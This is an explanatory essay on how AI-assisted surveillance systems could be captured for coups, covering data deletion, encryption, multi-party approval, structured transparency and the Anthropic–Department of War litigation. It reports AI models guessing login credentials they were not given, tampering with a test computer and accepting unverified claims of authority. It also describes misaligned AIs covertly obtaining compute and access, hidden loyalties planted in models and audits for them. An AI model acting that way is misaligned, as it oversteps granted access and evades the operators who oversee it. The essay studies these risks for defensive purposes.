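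The same document reports that some of Claude's training exercises accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login passwords it had not been given. Anthropic then tested for this behaviour in other settings, and every model it tried guessed at credentials every time. Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the test computer in about a fifth of attempts. Anthropic has removed the exercises that encouraged this from future training until it can fix them. An AI assistant that behaved this way in a police force might try to get past a login just to finish a routine search.

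Hacking ability and cheap analysis would help a human plotter and a misaligned AI equally well, but the two would face different obstacles. A human plotter can pay for computing power openly and may have a legal right to the data, but has to find a model that will cooperate. A misaligned AI doesn't have that problem, but it must obtain computing power and access without its operators noticing. Deploying an AI inside a monitoring system makes this much easier, because the agency supplies both the computing power and the access. Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Opus 4.8 lists "undermining decisions within major governments" among the ways a misaligned model could do harm.

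Both human plotters and misaligned AIs could also exploit a model's readiness to accept claims of authority. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than Claude Opus 5 to treat unverified claims of permission as genuine and then do things it would otherwise have declined. A colonel could pretend to speak for the defence minister, and a misaligned AI could pretend to be the colonel. Better verification would hinder both, but it would not stop a president attempting a self-coup, because the president's credentials are real.

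## Evidence on safeguards against capture

Some safeguards limit what anyone, even a president with valid credentials, can get from a monitoring system, either by reducing the data it holds or by requiring more than one person to authorize access. Several have worked against thieves, nosy officials and careless agencies, but there is much less evidence on whether they work against attempts to seize power.

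### Keeping less data

Deleting records quickly limits what someone who captures a monitoring system can search, however they captured it. If a town's cameras read 10,000 number plates a day, the system holds 300,000 readings when police keep them for 30 days and 70,000 when they keep them for seven. New Hampshire law requires police to delete a reading within three minutes if it matches no wanted vehicle, so the system would hold about 20 such readings at a time.

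The clearest evidence that keeping little data limits what a government can obtain comes from 2016, when a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded a user's records from the company behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company could supply only the dates the user had created the account and last connected, because it kept almost nothing else.

Deleting data also destroys evidence that might have exposed a plot, but a government may lose less than it expects. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog, reviewed the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records. It found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

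Someone who captures a monitoring system can stop it from deleting data and start a new archive, or buy one. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that the American government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argues that AI can now assemble such scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

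End-to-end encryption prevents the company that carries a message from reading it, so neither an order to the company nor a break-in at its servers reveals what people wrote. After the Salt Typhoon intrusions, the American cybersecurity agency CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. The advice is a strong endorsement because the same government's police had spent years asking for guaranteed access to encrypted messages.

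Encryption does not protect a message on the phone itself. In 2020 French police hacked the servers of EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and used them to send the phones software that copied messages. Police across Europe made more than 6,500 arrests as a result. A government can also make a company withdraw the protection. Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British users in February 2025, after the government secretly demanded access. Encryption also protects plotters as well as their opponents. Turkish officers coordinated part of the 2016 coup attempt in a WhatsApp group.

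Storing data locally means that an intruder or a corrupt insider gets only one part of it. During the Covid pandemic, Singapore's contact-tracing app sent a user's list of contacts to the government if the user tested positive. The government had said it would use the data only for tracing, but in January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain it and had done so in a murder investigation. Apple and Google's design, by contrast, compared codes on each phone and never created a central list of contacts, so the police had nothing similar to demand.

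Local storage fails when one authority commands all the custodians, as the German occupiers did with the Dutch municipal registers. It can also fail when an agency has broad rights to search the records. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and left the records with the phone companies, but the agency could still request those connected to particular targets. In 2017 the NSA received 534 million records, many of them duplicates, under orders covering 40 targets.

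### Requiring more than one person to agree

If two bodies must approve a search, anyone trying to capture the system has to win over both. If the chance of winning over each is one in ten, the chance of winning over both is one in a hundred when the bodies are independent, but it may be close to one in ten when the same leader can dismiss both heads. Engineers can build the rule into the software by splitting the decryption key between the two bodies so that neither part reveals anything alone. This also stops intruders and dishonest insiders who obtain only one part.

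Greece once required two prosecutors to approve a wiretap on national security grounds, but cut this to one in 2018. In 2021 prosecutors issued 15,475 such orders, about 42 a day. One order let the intelligence service tap the phone of Nikos Androulakis, who was about to become leader of an opposition party. When the tap became public in 2022, the head of the service resigned and the government restored the requirement for a second prosecutor. Nobody can show that a second prosecutor would have refused the order, but 42 a day were too many for anyone to review each one carefully.

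A warrant requirement makes one of the approvers a judge, from a different branch of government. It mainly blocks capture by order, and it gives officials a familiar reason to refuse, as South Korea's police chief says he did in 2024. Its weakness is that the judge usually hears only the government's side. Judges approved all four of the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications.

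Tamper-evident logs make misuse hard to hide, but they do not block it. Each entry in such a log includes a short code computed from the entry before it. Altering an old entry changes every later code, so anyone who has kept a recent code can detect the change. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind for the certificates that prove a website's identity. In 2015, Google used these logs to discover that Symantec, a security company, had issued certificates for google.com without permission.

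People under surveillance usually can't check the log for their own names, as Google did, so somebody else has to read it. Auditors found that an FBI analyst had searched a store of foreign intelligence for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The bureau then tightened its rules, for example by making lawyers approve large batches of searches. It ran as many as 3.4 million searches for Americans in the year to November 2021, and about 57,000 two years later. The real improvement was smaller, because one hacking investigation accounted for over half of the first figure and the counting method changed. In May 2025 the FBI closed the office that had audited its compliance and gave the work to another division.

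### Separate services and missed plots

If police and intelligence services are separate, someone who captures one does not gain the powers of both. An intelligence agency that identifies an opponent must still persuade the police to make the arrest. In 1949 the Allied occupation authorities allowed West Germany a domestic intelligence agency on condition that it had no police powers, because the Gestapo had combined both roles.

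Barriers between security agencies can also hinder efforts to stop killers. According to the 9/11 Commission, FBI officials misunderstood the rules that separated intelligence from criminal investigations, and in August 2001 they kept criminal investigators out of the search for one of the future hijackers. In Germany, a neo-Nazi group murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007, and the authorities did not connect the crimes to it until 2011. A parliamentary inquiry blamed poor cooperation among the country's many police and intelligence agencies, among other failings.

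Germany did better against an alleged coup plot. In December 2022 about 3,000 police officers carried out raids and arrested 25 people whom prosecutors accused of planning to storm parliament and overthrow the state. The services were still legally separate, but they could exchange information about particular suspects. A group that large is fairly easy to detect, so the case does not show that a dispersed system would catch three careful officers. A central database might not catch them either if they seldom wrote anything down.

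### An answer without the files

Oversight can create a new point of capture. To find out whether the security service is tracking members of parliament, a parliamentary committee could demand the full list of targets, but then somebody on the committee could leak it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) proposes structured transparency, which uses cryptography and rules to give an overseer the answer to one agreed question without the underlying data.

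Suppose parliament has three members and the service is tracking three people. Both sides use the same public formula to turn phone numbers into codes. Parliament's codes are 4, 9 and 13, and the service's are 9, 6 and 18, so the person with code 9 is on both lists. Each side then chooses a secret exponent, 3 for parliament and 5 for the service. Every result is the remainder after dividing by 23.

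| Step | Parliament's list | Service's list |
|---|---|---|
| Starting codes | 4, 9, 13 | 9, 6, 18 |
| The list's owner applies its secret power | 18, 16, 12 | 8, 2, 3 |
| The other side applies its own power | 3, 6, 18 | 6, 8, 4 |

Applying the two powers in either order gives the same result, so the shared person becomes 6 on both lists. The committee sees one match and learns that the service is tracking one member. It cannot tell which member, because the service shuffles parliament's list before returning it, and it does not learn who the service's other targets are. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work backwards to the codes.

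In 2015 Estonian researchers used a different form of computation on encrypted data to study whether students were dropping out because they had jobs. They linked about ten million tax records to more than half a million education records without anyone having to see the combined files. The method could also narrow the kind of monitoring Bostrom defends, for example by letting police learn only that someone had bought two dangerous ingredients.

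A dishonest service could leave the member off its list, so the committee would need a second source, such as a tamper-evident log that phone companies keep of location requests. The committee could also cheat by asking about one member at a time, so the rules must set a minimum group size. Even a perfect system only reports the tracking, and somebody must still act on the report.

### Rules on the AI

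If AI systems search the monitoring data, they could also refuse to. Forethought recommends designing military command systems so that no single person can direct enough AI systems to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials, perhaps with a judicial veto. Forethought also recommends that developers review usage records across many sessions, since each step of a plot can look innocent alone, and that they configure AI to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup.

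The report recommends independent audits, with access to a model's internal workings and training data, to catch secret loyalties. This has some experimental support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with it, failed. But a chief executive planting a loyalty would try harder to hide it than these researchers did.

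Forethought also recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers, so that the systems could monitor one another. This would block capture through a single supplier if the systems did not share flaws. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million tests. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. AI models trained on much the same text may share even more flaws.

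Some AI developers have published bans on using their models to seize power or conduct mass surveillance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, and asks it to think of itself as one of the many hands that such seizures have always needed. The ban is absolute only in flagrant cases, and Claude must use judgement in others. The constitution states that some specialised models do not fully fit it. OpenAI's Model Spec states that nobody should use its models for mass surveillance or persecution.

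Hall's experiments on routine programming jobs suggest that such rules are much weaker when the purpose is in the background. Forethought also acknowledges that rules are easier for an ambitious leader to remove if they make AI less useful.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, tested whether a supplier can keep restrictions on how its AI is used when the customer objects. The company's terms had always banned the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

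Amodei supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. In his view, such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. He accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". At a meeting on 24 February 2026, he gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws on 3 March.

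The department said it feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December that the department call it in real time to request an exception to one of Anthropic's bans. He also objected that an executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that, according to media reports in the court record, this operation was the capture of Venezuela's president. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

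Anthropic won the first ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. Nothing in the record contradicted Anthropic's evidence that it could not see the department's prompts or shut down a deployed model. She set aside the designation under one law and blocked the wider bans, but noted that the department could buy AI from any supplier it chose.

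On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who manipulates a product to deny its function, and that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges reasoned that even without a remote switch, Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law concerned deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat.

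On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. For now, the department may exclude Claude from its supply chain.

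### Who should decide

A serious objection to Anthropic's position is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company able to forbid surveillance could also forbid something voters want. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential military technology keeping control over its lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure the technology will work.

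Anthropic could reply that refusing to sell something is different from giving orders, and that the department was free to buy elsewhere. The word "lawful" also offers little protection in a self-coup, because the president's lawyers decide first what it means and courts may take months to disagree. A written ban gives an engineer or officer something definite to cite in the meantime. But the California court found that Anthropic's ban was purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. It would have stopped a secret surveillance programme only if somebody had reported it.

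According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software and can check that nobody crosses its red lines. These include mass domestic surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that OpenAI's claim to have ruled out such surveillance appears misleading at best, and The Intercept (2026) objects that the public has been given no proof.

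If OpenAI's account is right, its checks could detect violations that Anthropic could not detect under its contract. But a supplier that can watch and block a government's use of AI also has the kind of access that makes capture through the supplier possible. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested partly on the fear that Anthropic had this access, which it turned out not to have. Having several suppliers protects a government against one disloyal company, but it also makes one company's refusal easier to ignore. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns.

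Having a legislature set the limit instead would answer most of the objection about private power. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to do so in its annual defence bill. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. A statute is harder to drop than a contract term, though a president who controls the legislature can have it repealed.

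### When one leader controls every check

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that some cannot be removed without another party's consent, that removing well-justified ones has significant downsides, and that leaders may never consider a coup if they see no clear opportunity. The last point is plausible but hard to test, because there is no record of the coups that leaders never considered.

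Safeguards also differ in how quickly a leader could undo them. Apart from the historical examples, the times below are rough guesses.

| Safeguard | What the leader would have to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants | Declare an emergency and ignore the courts | Hours |
| Tamper-evident logs | Stop publishing them, which outsiders would notice | Hours |
| Separate services | Put them under one loyal chief | About a day in Seoul in 1979 |
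| Two approving bodies | Replace or intimidate the head of one | Days or weeks |
| Deletion | Switch it off and wait for new records | Weeks |
| Local storage | Make each custodian hand over its files | 58 days for the expanded SAVE |
| End-to-end encryption | Infect phones or make suppliers change their software | Days for a few people, months for a population |
| Several AI suppliers | Replace one that refuses | Up to six months for Claude |

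Safeguards that depend on an official's consent are quicker to remove than those that keep data from existing or out of the government's hands. Greek officials could approve a wiretap on a politician in a day, but a phone company cannot produce records it has already deleted. Safeguards that take longer to remove still give little protection against a patient leader, who can dismantle them years in advance and cite a respectable reason, such as fraud or terrorism. They are more useful against a sudden attempt to seize power, such as the one South Korea's parliament voted down within hours in 2024.
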